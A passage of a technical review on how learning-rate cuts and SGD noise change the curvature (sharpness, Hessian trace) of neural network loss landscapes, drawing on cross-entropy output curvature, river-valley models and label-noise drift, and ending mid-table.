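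Valleys can also be lopsided. Hu and colleagues analyse the loss x²/2 + a(sin x − x), where a is between 0 and 1 and the minimum is at zero. They prove that under SGD with a constant learning rate, the weight is above zero on average. The curvature, 1 − a sin x, is lower just above zero than at the minimum. The noise therefore keeps the weight, on average, on the flatter side of the valley, and cutting the learning rate would move it back toward the minimum, where the loss is slightly sharper.

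It is not obvious which kind of wall real networks have. In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) found numerically that the loss near minima grows more slowly than the square of the distance from the minimum. The walls therefore curve less higher up, so sinking toward the floor should raise the sharpness. If the ResNet-32 whose spectrum contracted had such walls, something else must have outweighed this effect, such as the tendency of cross-entropy's curvature to shrink with the loss. But a network at its first learning-rate cut may still be far from a minimum, and the walls there could have a different shape.

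*Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* (Yaida, 2018) derives relations between quantities that can be measured during training. These relations give estimates of the size of the Hessian and of how far the loss departs from a quadratic with constant noise. Applying them before and after a learning rate cut could help show whether that departure is large enough to matter.

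Another test would be to continue training at a learning rate of 0.1 and measure the Hessian at averaged weights. Many practitioners keep an exponential moving average of the weights, updating it at each step to β times the old average plus (1 − β) times the current weights. By a formula that Hu and colleagues give, β = 0.9 reduces the variance in the worked example from 0.01 to 0.00053, exactly as much as cutting the learning rate does. If a smaller spread explains the contraction, much of the contraction should already appear at the averaged weights.

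However, averaging and decay are not fully interchangeable in practice. Hu and colleagues trained an image generator with 675 million weights and measured its image quality by FID, where lower is better. After 400,000 steps, the model scored 9.21 with a constant learning rate and averaging. When the rate was decayed over the last 40,000 steps, it scored 9.49 without averaging and 9.12 with it. They did not measure curvature, so we cannot tell from these results whether the averaged and decayed weights differ in sharpness.

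### Weights that bounce between walls

Most of the evidence that the weights of real networks stay above a valley floor comes from measurements of the loss. Xing and colleagues computed the full training loss at ten points between the weights before and after each step. For most of training, the loss dipped between the two endpoints, as it would if each step carried the weights from one wall of the valley to the opposite one. They also measured the Hessian, but only at a constant learning rate.

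They also counted barriers, points between two steps where the loss was higher than at either step. In a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, they found none in the first or tenth epoch and 13 in the hundredth, out of about 450 steps per epoch.

To measure height above the floor, they took the average loss at the two ends of a step and subtracted the lowest loss in between:

| Network | Learning rate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 25 | Epoch 100 |
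|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.0199 | 0.0104 | 0.0025 |
| VGG-11 | 0.05 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 | 0.0035 | 0.0011 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.3 | 0.0380 | 0.0131 | 0.0094 | 0.0017 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.15 | 0.0084 | 0.0034 | 0.0020 | 0.0013 |

The height was always lower at the lower learning rate. In the VGG-11, halving the rate reduced the height about sixfold in the first epoch and a little more than twofold in the hundredth. The quadratic formula predicts a halving when ηλ is small and a larger reduction near the stability limit. A sixfold reduction would require ηλ to be about 1.6 at the higher rate. This comparison is rough because the curvature and noise could also differ between the separate runs used for the two rates. The lowest point between two steps may also not be the true floor of the valley.

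Bouncing can also occur without SGD noise. Xing and colleagues saw it under full-batch gradient descent too, where consecutive gradients pointed in almost opposite directions after about 20 steps. The likely cause there is curvature close to the stability limit. A high learning rate can therefore keep the weights above the floor through either SGD noise or this curvature effect, and the loss measured between steps does not show which one is responsible.

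One result from Xing and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a fixed curvature. In the one-direction model, the correlation between consecutive batch gradients is −ηλ/2, which depends on the learning rate but not on the batch size. But in real networks, they found that larger batches made consecutive gradients point in more nearly opposite directions, while changing the learning rate had no significant effect.

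This would make sense if the curvature adjusts to the training settings. If λ is higher in runs with a lower η, the product ηλ can stay about the same, and if λ is higher with larger batches, the correlation becomes more negative. The learning rate part of this explanation fits *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, where sharpness peaked higher at the lower learning rate. A model with fixed curvature can describe the first few steps after a learning rate cut, but probably not the rest of the run.

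### The river-valley model

When a language model is trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the loss stays fairly high while the learning rate is constant and then falls sharply during the final decay. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains this by describing the loss as a valley with a river along its floor. On the river, the gradient points in the flattest direction of the Hessian. The other directions are steep hillsides.

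The loss is then the height of the river plus the height of the weights above it on the hillsides. A high learning rate moves the weights downstream quickly but keeps them high on the hillsides, which hides their progress. For a straight river and a small constant η, Wen and colleagues give the hillside part as (d − 1)ησ²/2, up to small errors, where d is the number of weights. This is twice what the one-direction formula gives for small ηλ, but both are proportional to η. When the learning rate decays, the hillside part shrinks with it, and the progress downstream shows in the loss.

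*Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) cites loss curves as the evidence for this picture. A warmup-stable-decay schedule gives a higher loss than a cosine schedule while its learning rate is constant, and a lower loss after the decay.

Wen and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights at a constant learning rate and computed the loss on the line between its weights after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss along this line had the shape of a valley. They then went back to the checkpoint at 20 billion tokens and decayed the learning rate over the next 5 billion. The loss fell smoothly along the line from that checkpoint to the new final weights, as it would if the weights were moving down a hillside.

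Neither experiment measured the Hessian. The model can explain why the loss falls during a decay, but it explains little about changes in sharpness. The proof for SGD assumes that the third derivatives of the loss are small, so the curvature hardly changes as the weights sink toward the valley floor.

They suggest that the steep hillsides come from words that are hard to predict. In a toy language that pairs cities with the names of their residents, they show that the Hessian trace for a city at the minimum is 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each name. The trace is close to 0 if almost everyone has the same name and 0.5 if the residents are split evenly between two names. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on this language, decaying the learning rate lowered the loss more for cities with more varied names (rank correlation 0.388). They calculated the curvature for the toy model, but measured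 only the loss in GPT-2.

Liu and colleagues tested the predicted link between loss and learning rate more directly. They trained GPT-2 small for 9,000 steps, including 7,000 at a constant rate of 0.0006, and then decayed the rate over 1,000 steps to various final values. The final validation loss was close to 3.145 + 110η, where η is the final learning rate, except at the lowest values of η. By this fit, noise at the full rate of 0.0006 adds about 0.066 to the loss.

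The loss was lowest at a final learning rate of about 0.00005, and decaying to a lower rate gave a higher loss. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rate decaying too fast for the weights to settle, as the one-direction model predicts for flat directions.

They calculate from the slope of 110 and an estimate of the gradient noise that the model has about 5 million valley directions, or 4 per cent of its weights. The calculation assumes a simplified version of Adam without momentum, and they did not check the result against the Hessian.

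### Predicting the loss from the learning rate and the noise

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, used the same idea to predict whole loss curves. They trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to predict the pixels of small images, and measured the gradient noise along the way. Their formula is

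L′ ≈ L + α(η′ − η)Tr(Σ′).

Here L is the loss of a reference run at a constant learning rate η, and L′ is the loss of a run on another schedule, with current rate η′. We compare the runs at points where their learning rates so far add up to the same total. Tr(Σ′) is the total variance of the gradient noise in the second run, after Adam's rescaling. For a quadratic loss with small steps, α should be 1/4.

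A single value, α = 0.21, closely fitted the transformers' loss curves across different schedules, model sizes and training lengths. For simpler fully connected networks on a synthetic task, the best value was 0.26. Both are close to 1/4, which is good evidence that noise explains much of the fall in loss during a decay. But the formula needs the noise from the run whose loss it predicts, so it cannot forecast that loss in advance. It also assumes that the learning rate changes slowly compared with the time the weights take to settle, which is not true just after an abrupt cut.

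Qiu and colleagues did not measure the Hessian, but they did measure how the noise changed when the learning rate decayed. The effect of this change was typically 3 to 10 times smaller than that of the lower learning rate itself, but not negligible. From this they infer that the gradient covariance or the Hessian trace changed considerably, which they expected because lower learning rates generally go with larger Hessian eigenvalues. Including the change in noise sometimes made the predictions worse, so the loss curves don't reliably show how much the curvature changed.

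## Why the curvature of cross-entropy shrinks as the loss falls

Ghorbani and colleagues trained their classifier with cross-entropy, whose curvature depends on how confident the network is. An example that the network classifies correctly with near certainty adds very little curvature to the training loss. If a learning rate cut makes the predictions more confident, the sharpness can fall even if the way the network's outputs depend on its weights barely changes.

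### Splitting the Hessian in two

Take a single training example and a network with one output z. The loss ℓ(z) depends on the weights only through z, and differentiating it twice with respect to the weights gives

ℓ″(z) ∇z ∇zᵀ + ℓ′(z) ∇²z.

Here ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output, ∇z is the vector of first derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, and ∇²z is the matrix of its second derivatives. The first term is large when the loss curves strongly in the output and the output is sensitive to the weights. The second is large when the loss still has a steep slope in the output and the output curves strongly in the weights.

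A classifier with k classes has k outputs, called logits. Let J be the matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, with one row per logit, and let A be the k × k matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. The Hessian for one example is then

JᵀAJ + Σⱼ (∂ℓ/∂zⱼ) ∇²zⱼ.

J describes how sensitive the outputs are to the weights, and A is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The average of JᵀAJ over the training examples is the Gauss-Newton matrix, and the average of the sum is the remainder.

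Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so the Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and any negative eigenvalues of the Hessian must come from the remainder. For cross-entropy, ∂ℓ/∂zⱼ is the predicted probability of class j minus its target, so the remainder tends to shrink as the predictions approach their targets. This could explain why the negative eigenvalues in Ghorbani and colleagues' ResNet-32 also shrank after the cut.

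Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, discuss when the remainder is small enough to ignore. Near a minimum the average gradient is close to zero, but the slopes ℓ′ on individual examples may not be. The remainder still averages out if these slopes are uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the outputs. Measurements suggest that the remainder usually has little effect on the sharpness. MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 classifiers with step decay and found that the largest eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian were almost always very similar at the end of training.

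### How confidence lowers the output curvature

With two classes, let p be the probability the network gives to the correct one. The margin m is the network's output, signed so that positive values favour the correct class. Then p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the loss is −log p, and the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output is p(1 − p).

| Probability of the correct class | Margin | Loss | Output curvature |
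|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0101 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

Raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the output curvature from 0.09 to 0.0099, a factor of nine. When the probability is close to 1, the curvature almost equals the loss, so it shrinks as the loss falls.

At the top of the table, the curvature rises as the loss falls. It nearly triples when the probability of the correct class rises from 0.1 to 0.5, because the network's prediction goes from confidently wrong to uncertain. A falling loss therefore lowers the output curvature only once the network classifies most examples correctly.

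With more classes, the output curvature is

A = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where p is now the vector of predicted probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. The diagonal entries of A are pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) and the others are −pᵢpⱼ. All of them approach zero as one probability approaches 1. If a network with three classes moves from (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), the largest eigenvalue of A falls from 0.135 to about 0.015, and its trace falls from 0.185 to about 0.020.

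*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) derives an exact Hessian trace for the weights of a convolutional layer. One factor in the formula is the trace of A, Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). With ten classes, this factor is 0.9 when the network assigns every class the same probability, and it approaches zero as the predictions become confident.

### Sharpness, trace and Fisher information

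If A shrinks ninefold on every example while J stays the same, the Gauss-Newton matrix and each of its eigenvalues also shrink ninefold. The sharpness and the trace then fall by the same factor, and the whole spectrum contracts toward zero, much as Ghorbani and colleagues saw.

The curvature falls less uniformly when some examples remain difficult. Suppose there are 100 examples with two classes, and their vectors ∇z have equal length and are perpendicular to one another. Each example then has its own eigenvalue. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.99 on 99 of them and stays at 0.9 on the last, the trace falls by a factor of 8.4 but the sharpness does not change. If the vectors all pointed in the same direction, both would fall by a factor of 8.4. Real networks are somewhere in between, so a few hard examples could keep the sharpness up after the trace has fallen.

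The trace is also related to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the predicted probabilities. To compute it, one draws a label at random from the network's own predictions, takes the gradient g of that label's log-probability, and averages ggᵀ over many draws. With two classes, the draw gives the correct label with probability p, and the squared slope in the output is then (1 − p)². Otherwise it is p². The average is

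p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

which is exactly the output curvature. For softmax cross-entropy, the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are therefore the same. Their trace is the average squared length of the sampled gradients, and estimating it requires no second derivatives.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use this to estimate flatness in language models from 64 sampled gradients per model. The result equals the trace of the full Hessian only if the remainder's trace is zero, as it is at a minimum where the model fits the data well. O'Neill and colleagues note that base models, not yet fine-tuned on the task, are far from this condition.

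The output curvature equals the average squared slope of the loss only when the labels are sampled from the model's predictions. If the network gives the true label a probability of 0.99, the squared slope for that label is 0.0001, about a hundredth of the output curvature. SGD noise comes from gradients on the true labels, so it can shrink faster than the curvature in a network that fits its training set confidently.

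### How a learning rate cut could set this off

Cutting the learning rate reduces the SGD noise in the weights, and the training loss falls quickly. In a classifier that is already mostly accurate, a lower training loss means more confident predictions, which reduce the output curvature on most examples. Sharpness then falls unless the outputs' sensitivity to the weights grows enough to compensate. If the predicted probability p goes from 0.9 to 0.99, the squared sensitivity would have to grow about ninefold to keep the sharpness unchanged.

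Training can raise confidence simply by scaling up the final layer. Multiplying that layer by s multiplies every margin by s. It also multiplies the outputs' sensitivity to the earlier layers by s, so the squared sensitivity grows by s². Suppose there are two classes and every example has the same margin:

| Change in p | Scaling s | Squared sensitivity to earlier layers | Output curvature | Product |
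|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 2.1 | Rises 4.4-fold | 0.24 to 0.21 | Rises 3.8-fold |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 2.1 | Rises 4.4-fold | 0.09 to 0.0099 | Falls by half |

The product peaks at a probability of about 0.92. The same increase in scale can therefore sharpen the loss while the network's predictions are uncertain and flatten it once they are confident. This would fit the finding by Jastrzębski and colleagues that early learning rate cuts raised curvature while late cuts could lower it, although a real cut changes much more than the scale of one layer.

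Granziol makes a similar argument for all the layers. As the weights grow, the outputs' derivatives grow roughly as a power of the weights, while the output curvature shrinks exponentially. The exponential decay eventually outweighs the growth, so the sharpness and the trace should both approach zero as the loss does. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) prove that the largest eigenvalue tends to zero if the predicted probabilities converge to the labels and the network's derivatives stay bounded. The second condition is strong, because softmax probabilities approach 1 only as the margins grow to infinity, and the derivatives could grow with them.

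This explanation of Ghorbani and colleagues' result is an inference. None of the experiments below tracks margins, output curvature and sharpness through a learning rate cut. One could test the explanation with fairly little compute by recording the average of p(1 − p) and the largest eigenvalue of the average of JᵀJ just before the cut and at several points after it. If the explanation is right, the average of p(1 − p) should fall by a larger factor than the eigenvalue rises.

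### Margins and sharpness at the end of training

The best evidence for the later steps of the chain comes from Cohen and colleagues, who investigated why sharpness fell at the end of training with cross-entropy. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 and tracked the margin and output curvature on ten examples. They also measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, of the Gauss-Newton matrix, and of the average of JᵀJ, which is the Gauss-Newton matrix without the output curvature.

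At the end of training, all ten margins rose and all ten output curvatures fell. The largest eigenvalue of the average of JᵀJ kept rising, but those of the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian fell together. The network's outputs had therefore become more sensitive to the weights, but the sharpness fell because the output curvature fell faster than this sensitivity rose. The same pattern appeared in a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

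These experiments show that the mechanism can outweigh growing sensitivity without a cut in the learning rate, but not how much or how soon a cut increases the network's confidence.

Squared loss serves as a control because the second derivative of ½(z − y)² with respect to the output z is always 1, however well the network fits the target y. Cohen and colleagues trained the same small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with each loss, using steps small enough to keep the sharpness below the stability limit. With squared loss, the sharpness rose until the end of training, apart from a brief dip at the start, whereas with cross-entropy it rose and then dropped at the end.

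One could test this explanation by training the ResNet-32 with squared loss and making the same learning rate cut. Squared loss has constant curvature with respect to the network's outputs, so a fall in output curvature could not contribute to the contraction of the spectrum. If the spectrum still contracted, something else would have to be the cause, such as the weights moving down to a less curved part of the valley. If it contracted only with cross-entropy, that would be good evidence that falling output curvature explains the contraction.

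The late drop also occurs under SGD. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, found that with cross-entropy the sharpness rises and then falls abruptly near convergence, and they call this the crucial difference from squared loss. They saw a similar decline in preconditioned sharpness with full-batch Adam.

MacDonald and colleagues come closest to testing the mechanism in runs with step decay. They trained for 90 epochs with batches of 128 and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 50 and 80. They report that without weight decay, the Hessian often collapsed to zero as the training loss went to zero, and they attribute this to the vanishing output curvature. But their plots for these runs show only the end of training, so we can't tell how much of the collapse followed the cuts.

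Weight decay works against the collapse because it keeps the weights, and so the margins, from growing indefinitely. Granziol tested its effect on several networks. The most informative is the simplest, a logistic regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its logits are linear in the weights, so J depends only on the images and the remainder is exactly zero. Apart from the tiny curvature of the penalty itself, any difference between runs must come from the output curvature:

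| L2 coefficient | Sharpness | Mean eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.26 | 0.0132 |
| 0.0001 | 14.17 | 0.0153 |
| 0.0005 | 15.84 | 0.0171 |

From the first row to the last, the sharpness rises by 29 per cent, and the mean eigenvalue and the trace both rise by 30 per cent. One would expect such similar increases if the output curvature changed by a similar factor on most examples.

The effect was much larger in a 164-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100, where the Frobenius norm was 0.003 with L2 regularisation and 0.00005 without. But unlike the logistic regression, this network had batch normalisation, so part of the difference may come only from the size of its weights.

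One result suggests that confident predictions do not cause every fall in sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues trained with SGD and batches of only 8 examples, sharpness started to fall when training accuracy was just 66 per cent. They say that the cross-entropy effect does not explain this. Many examples would still have had small or negative margins then, so small batches must be able to lower sharpness in some other way. A fall in sharpness after a learning rate cut could also have more than one cause.

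### Label smoothing, noisy labels and hard data

Label smoothing should limit how far the curvature can fall. If the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of nine others, the network predicts exactly these values at the minimum, and the trace of A is 0.171. Without smoothing, the trace could approach zero.

Ghorbani and colleagues probably used about this much smoothing, because the lowest possible loss with these targets is 0.500 and their runs reached 0.509. Suppose the network gave the correct class a probability of 0.7 before the cut and divided the rest equally among the other classes. The trace of A would then be 0.50, and it would fall about threefold if the network's probabilities reached the targets. The mechanism could therefore still shrink the curvature substantially in their network, but not to zero.

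MacDonald and colleagues tested label smoothing by training a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with SGD for 90 epochs. With ordinary labels, the outputs kept growing and the sharpness eventually collapsed to zero. With smoothed labels, the sharpness levelled off above zero, as the account predicts.

In the first epoch the order was the opposite, and stronger smoothing went with a smaller rise in sharpness. MacDonald and colleagues explain that smoothing brings the targets for different classes closer together, so the outputs need to vary less between images.

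With noisy labels, how far the curvature shrinks depends on whether the network memorises the errors. Suppose a two-class dataset has 10 per cent of its labels flipped at random. A network that cannot distinguish the flipped labels from the correct ones minimises the loss by giving the original label a probability of 0.9. Its output curvature then stays at 0.09, and a learning rate cut cannot push it much lower without raising the loss.

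A large enough network can instead fit every flipped label with confidence, and its output curvature can then approach zero. But to do this it must give very different outputs for similar images. MacDonald and colleagues prove a lower bound on how sensitive the outputs are to the input, and this bound grows when images with different targets are close together. They argue that greater sensitivity to the input usually makes the loss sharper. Noisy labels should therefore raise the peak in sharpness and delay its fall. Cutting the learning rate before the network has memorised the flipped labels should also lower sharpness less than it would with clean labels.

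Data that are too hard to fit should have a similar effect. If a network still gives most correct answers a probability of about 0.5 after the cut, its output curvature stays near the maximum. One way to test this is to train the same classifier at several widths, with the narrowest too small to fit the training set, although width also affects how fast the outputs' sensitivity grows.

A similar limit applies to language models on words that are hard to predict, such as the names in Wen and colleagues' toy language. The output curvature on these words stays high however good the model becomes. Cutting the learning rate can still lower the loss by removing noise, but it leaves this curvature almost unchanged. Any growth in the outputs' sensitivity to the weights would then raise the sharpness directly, which could partly explain why sharpness rises in language models when the learning rate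 decays.

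## How training at a high learning rate before the drop affects sharpness

A classifier often trains for a hundred epochs at a high learning rate before the first cut. During that time, its weights bounce between the walls of a loss valley while drifting slowly along the floor, and SGD noise tends to push them toward places where the walls are less steep. A long high-rate phase can therefore leave the network in a flatter region, regardless of how the cut itself then changes the curvature.

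### How noise moves the weights along the floor

The simplest loss with this behaviour has two weights:

L(x, y) = ½h(y)x².

The floor is the line x = 0, where the loss is zero for every y. The curvature of the walls, h(y), is positive and changes along the floor. Suppose each batch gradient has noise of variance σ² in the x direction and none in the y direction.

The gradient with respect to y is ½h′(y)x², so a training step changes y by −½ηh′(y)x². The noise moves x to either side equally often, so x averages to zero. But x² is never negative, so the steps in y don't cancel, and they always lead toward smaller h. The steady variance of x is ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)), as in the one-direction model, so the average step in y is

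−η²σ²h′/(2h(2 − ηh)).

When ηh is small, this drift is about −η²σ²h′/(4h). One factor of η comes from the step length and the other from the spread of x, so cutting the learning rate tenfold slows the drift about a hundredfold if the noise is unchanged.

For example, take h(y) = 1 + y² and σ² = 1, and start at y = 3, where h is 10. The average step in y is −0.003 at η = 0.1 and −0.000016 at η = 0.01. The ratio between these steps is about 190. It would be about 100 if ηh were small at both rates, but ηh is 1 at the higher rate. If y follows these average steps, h falls from 10 to 5 in about 360 steps at the higher rate and about 56,000 at the lower one.

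Almost all of this movement happens before the first cut in a typical schedule. With 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, 50 at 0.01 and 50 at 0.001, the first stage contributes 99.5 per cent of the sum of η² over the run.

### What happens when the noise runs out

The drift depends on gradient noise, which can vanish. With squared loss, the gradient on one example is the error on that example times the gradient of the network's output on it. If the network fits every example exactly, these gradients are all zero, and so is every batch gradient. SGD then stops at the first point of zero loss it reaches, however sharp that point is.

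A learning rate cut can slow the drift by much more than a hundredfold, because the lower rate also lets the training loss fall, and the gradient noise falls with it. If σ² also dropped tenfold, the drift would be about a thousand times slower. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) describes how large steps before the cut keep the weights bouncing, so the loss levels off above zero, the noise persists, and the drift continues until the step size decreases.

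Theorists often study a version of SGD with label noise, which adds a fresh random error, +δ or −δ, to the target at every step. The gradient noise then persists even when the network fits the true targets exactly, because the gradient on an example is still ±δ times the gradient of the output. The covariance of this gradient noise is δ² times the Hessian, so in the two-variable model σ² = δ²h. For small ηh, the average step in y becomes −η²δ²h′/4, which moves y in the direction that decreases h.

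Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, point out that SGD with random label noise of ±δ is the same as ordinary SGD on a dataset with two copies of every example, one with its label raised by δ and one with it lowered. No network can fit both copies. They suggest, but do not prove, that other hard-to-fit data might keep ordinary SGD drifting in the same way.

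### Theorems about where the drift leads

Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, extend the two-variable argument to any number of steep and flat directions. Let T be the Hessian trace on the valley floor, S the batch size and M the number of training examples. To leading order in η, the average change in T per step is

−(η²/4S)(1 − S/M)‖∇T‖²,

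where ∇T is the slope of the trace along the floor. This is never positive, so the trace falls on average until it reaches a point where its slope is zero. With the full batch, S = M and the drift disappears.

The theorem assumes that the minima form a connected valley in which the loss is quadratic in the directions perpendicular to the floor, that the spread of the weights in the steep directions has already stabilized, and that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian. The last assumption is the most doubtful. With squared loss and an exact fit, for example, the batch noise is zero but the Hessian is not.

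Label noise satisfies this assumption at zero loss, so the theory for it is stronger. Blanc and colleagues show that a point with zero training error is stable under label-noise SGD only if no small movement along the zero-error set lowers the average squared gradient of the outputs. At zero training error, this average is proportional to the Hessian trace. Their proof covers about η^(−1.6) steps, in which the weights move a distance of order η^0.4. At η = 0.01, these powers are about 1,600 and 0.16. The distance shrinks to zero with η, so the result describes only the beginning of the drift.

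Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, follow the weights for longer. They prove that label-noise SGD comes close to a point where the loss L + (ηδ²/B)R is almost level, where B is the batch size and

R = −(1/2η) Σᵢ log(1 − ηλᵢ/2).

Here λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. The proof requires that the outputs vary smoothly with the weights, that training starts near zero loss, and that η stays below the stability limit by a fixed margin. It also requires a technical condition that excludes very flat regions where the loss is still above its minimum.

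For small η, R is a quarter of the trace. Near the stability limit it gives much more weight to the largest eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalue | Contribution to R at η = 0.01 | Contribution to R at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 19 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

An eigenvalue of 19 counts about 20 times as much as an eigenvalue of 1 at the lower rate and 58 times as much at the higher one. A high learning rate therefore speeds up the drift and directs it more strongly toward lower sharpness. Momentum adds to the effect, and Damian and colleagues find that with β = 0.9 the weight on R is ten times as large as without momentum.

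The theorem does not guarantee that the weights reach the flattest solution, because R can have zero gradient at other points. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that, under extra assumptions about the activation function, label-noise SGD with small enough steps reaches the lowest trace of any model with zero loss.

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) analyzes SGD with any noise covariance. It lets the learning rate η go to zero while the number of steps grows as 1/η², which is how long the drift takes to cover a fixed distance. The analysis assumes that the minima form a smooth surface with a constant number of steep directions, and that gradient flow from nearby points converges to it. Under these assumptions, label noise makes the weights move along the surface in the direction that reduces the trace of the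 Hessian fastest.

If the noise is equal in all directions, the weights wander randomly along the floor and drift toward a smaller product of the nonzero eigenvalues. The two-variable model behaves similarly when σ² is constant, since h′/h is the slope of log h. A smaller product does not always mean lower sharpness. For example, if two eigenvalues change from 10 and 1 to 11 and 0.5, their product falls from 10 to 5.5, but the sharpness rises by 1 and the trace by 0.5. Wei and Schwab constructed a four-weight loss in which the trace and the product tend to move in opposite directions. In that loss, noise aligned with the Hessian lowered the trace and equal noise in the steep directions lowered the product, as predicted.

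Ordinary batch noise may not lower any fixed measure of curvature. Damian and colleagues give an example in which this noise makes SGD cycle forever. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real networks drift toward flatter regions.

### Measuring curvature on the valley floor

Wei and Schwab trained an 18-layer residual network and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.1. They used cross-entropy with label smoothing and batches of 500 images. To find the floor below a given state of the network, they continued training from it with full-batch gradient descent until the training loss fell below about 0.005.

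They repeated this for thousands of states and checked the loss at ten points on the line between each pair of neighbouring floor points. After the first few epochs, the loss stayed low along the whole path, so the floor points appeared to lie in one connected valley. The Hessian trace at the floor points fell on average as training went on.

This is good evidence that the region itself became flatter. The learning rate never changed and every measurement was close to the floor, so neither a learning rate cut nor a change in height can explain the trend. However, the descent to the floor also used a learning rate of 0.1, which could have moved the weights away from sharp places. The residual network also has batch normalisation, so growing weights could account for part of the fall in sharpness.

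Wei and Schwab also tested how the change in the trace depends on the learning rate η, using a toy loss where the slope of each eigenvalue was constant. They let the weights settle for 1,000 steps and measured the change in the trace over the next 1,000. The change was proportional to η², as the theory predicts.

Damian and colleagues started a ResNet-18 from two solutions that fitted all of CIFAR-10's training images but generalised poorly. They obtained one by full-batch training and the other by having the network memorise random labels before learning the true ones. They then trained with batches of 256 and randomly flipped labels with probability 0.2. The network moved away from both solutions and the Hessian trace fell. The effect was stronger at higher learning rates.

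*The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) shows the same pattern in a simpler model, a product of matrices. Label-noise SGD kept lowering the trace of the Hessian after the training loss reached zero.

### Cutting the rate later without batch noise

The weights can also move along the floor without noise. In the two-variable model without noise, x grows at every step if h is above the stability limit of 2/η. As x² grows, it pushes harder on y, which lowers h until it falls below the limit and x starts to shrink. At η = 0.1, a run that starts slightly off the floor with h = 21.25 ends with h a little below 20. Unlike the drift from noise, this movement stops once the walls are flat enough for the learning rate.

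Wang and Roberts (2023), in *The instabilities of large learning rate training*, tested the effect of a late cut without batch noise. They used a small five-layer network and about 1,000 images from four classes of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, with all the images included at every step. They trained it at several high learning rates, cut the rate at different times to one low enough for stable training, and recorded the highest sharpness that followed.

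This maximum was generally lower the later they cut the rate, but it rose again for the last few cuts from rates of 0.25 and 0.30. Wang and Roberts attribute the general trend to instabilities, in which the sharpness crosses the stability limit and the loss briefly spikes. Most of the intervals between successive cut times contained a spike, but the last few may not have.

The companion paper *SANE* reports that at constant learning rates of 0.05 and 0.20, successive spikes gradually moved the network to flatter solutions. The direction of greatest curvature changed little after a spike at 0.05 but a great deal at 0.20, which suggests that the network had moved to a more distant region at the higher rate.

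Step size alone can therefore select flatter regions, at least in a small network. Even so, sharpness rose above its old limit when the learning rate was cut from 0.05 to 0.01. Making the cut later in training reduces how far sharpness can rise afterward.

### Cutting the rate later with small batches

Iyer, Thejas and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison with SGD in *Wide-minima Density Hypothesis and the Explore-Exploit Learning Rate Schedule*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, 50 times with each schedule. The schedules began with between 0 and 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 and divided the remaining epochs equally between 0.01 and 0.001. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in the loss within a small neighbourhood of the final weights, rather than as the largest eigenvalue.

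Networks trained for more epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 ended up flatter and differed less from one another. Lower training loss, which shrinks the curvature of cross-entropy, does not easily explain this, because the final training loss was slightly higher after 100 epochs at 0.1 (0.0021) than after none (0.0017). But training longer at 0.1 also left less time at the lower rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time at the high rate.

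A further experiment is harder to interpret. Iyer and colleagues kept the first stage at 100 epochs and varied how many of the remaining 100 they ran at 0.01 before switching to 0.001:

| Epochs at 0.01 | Training loss | Largest rise in loss nearby (per cent) | Rise divided by training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
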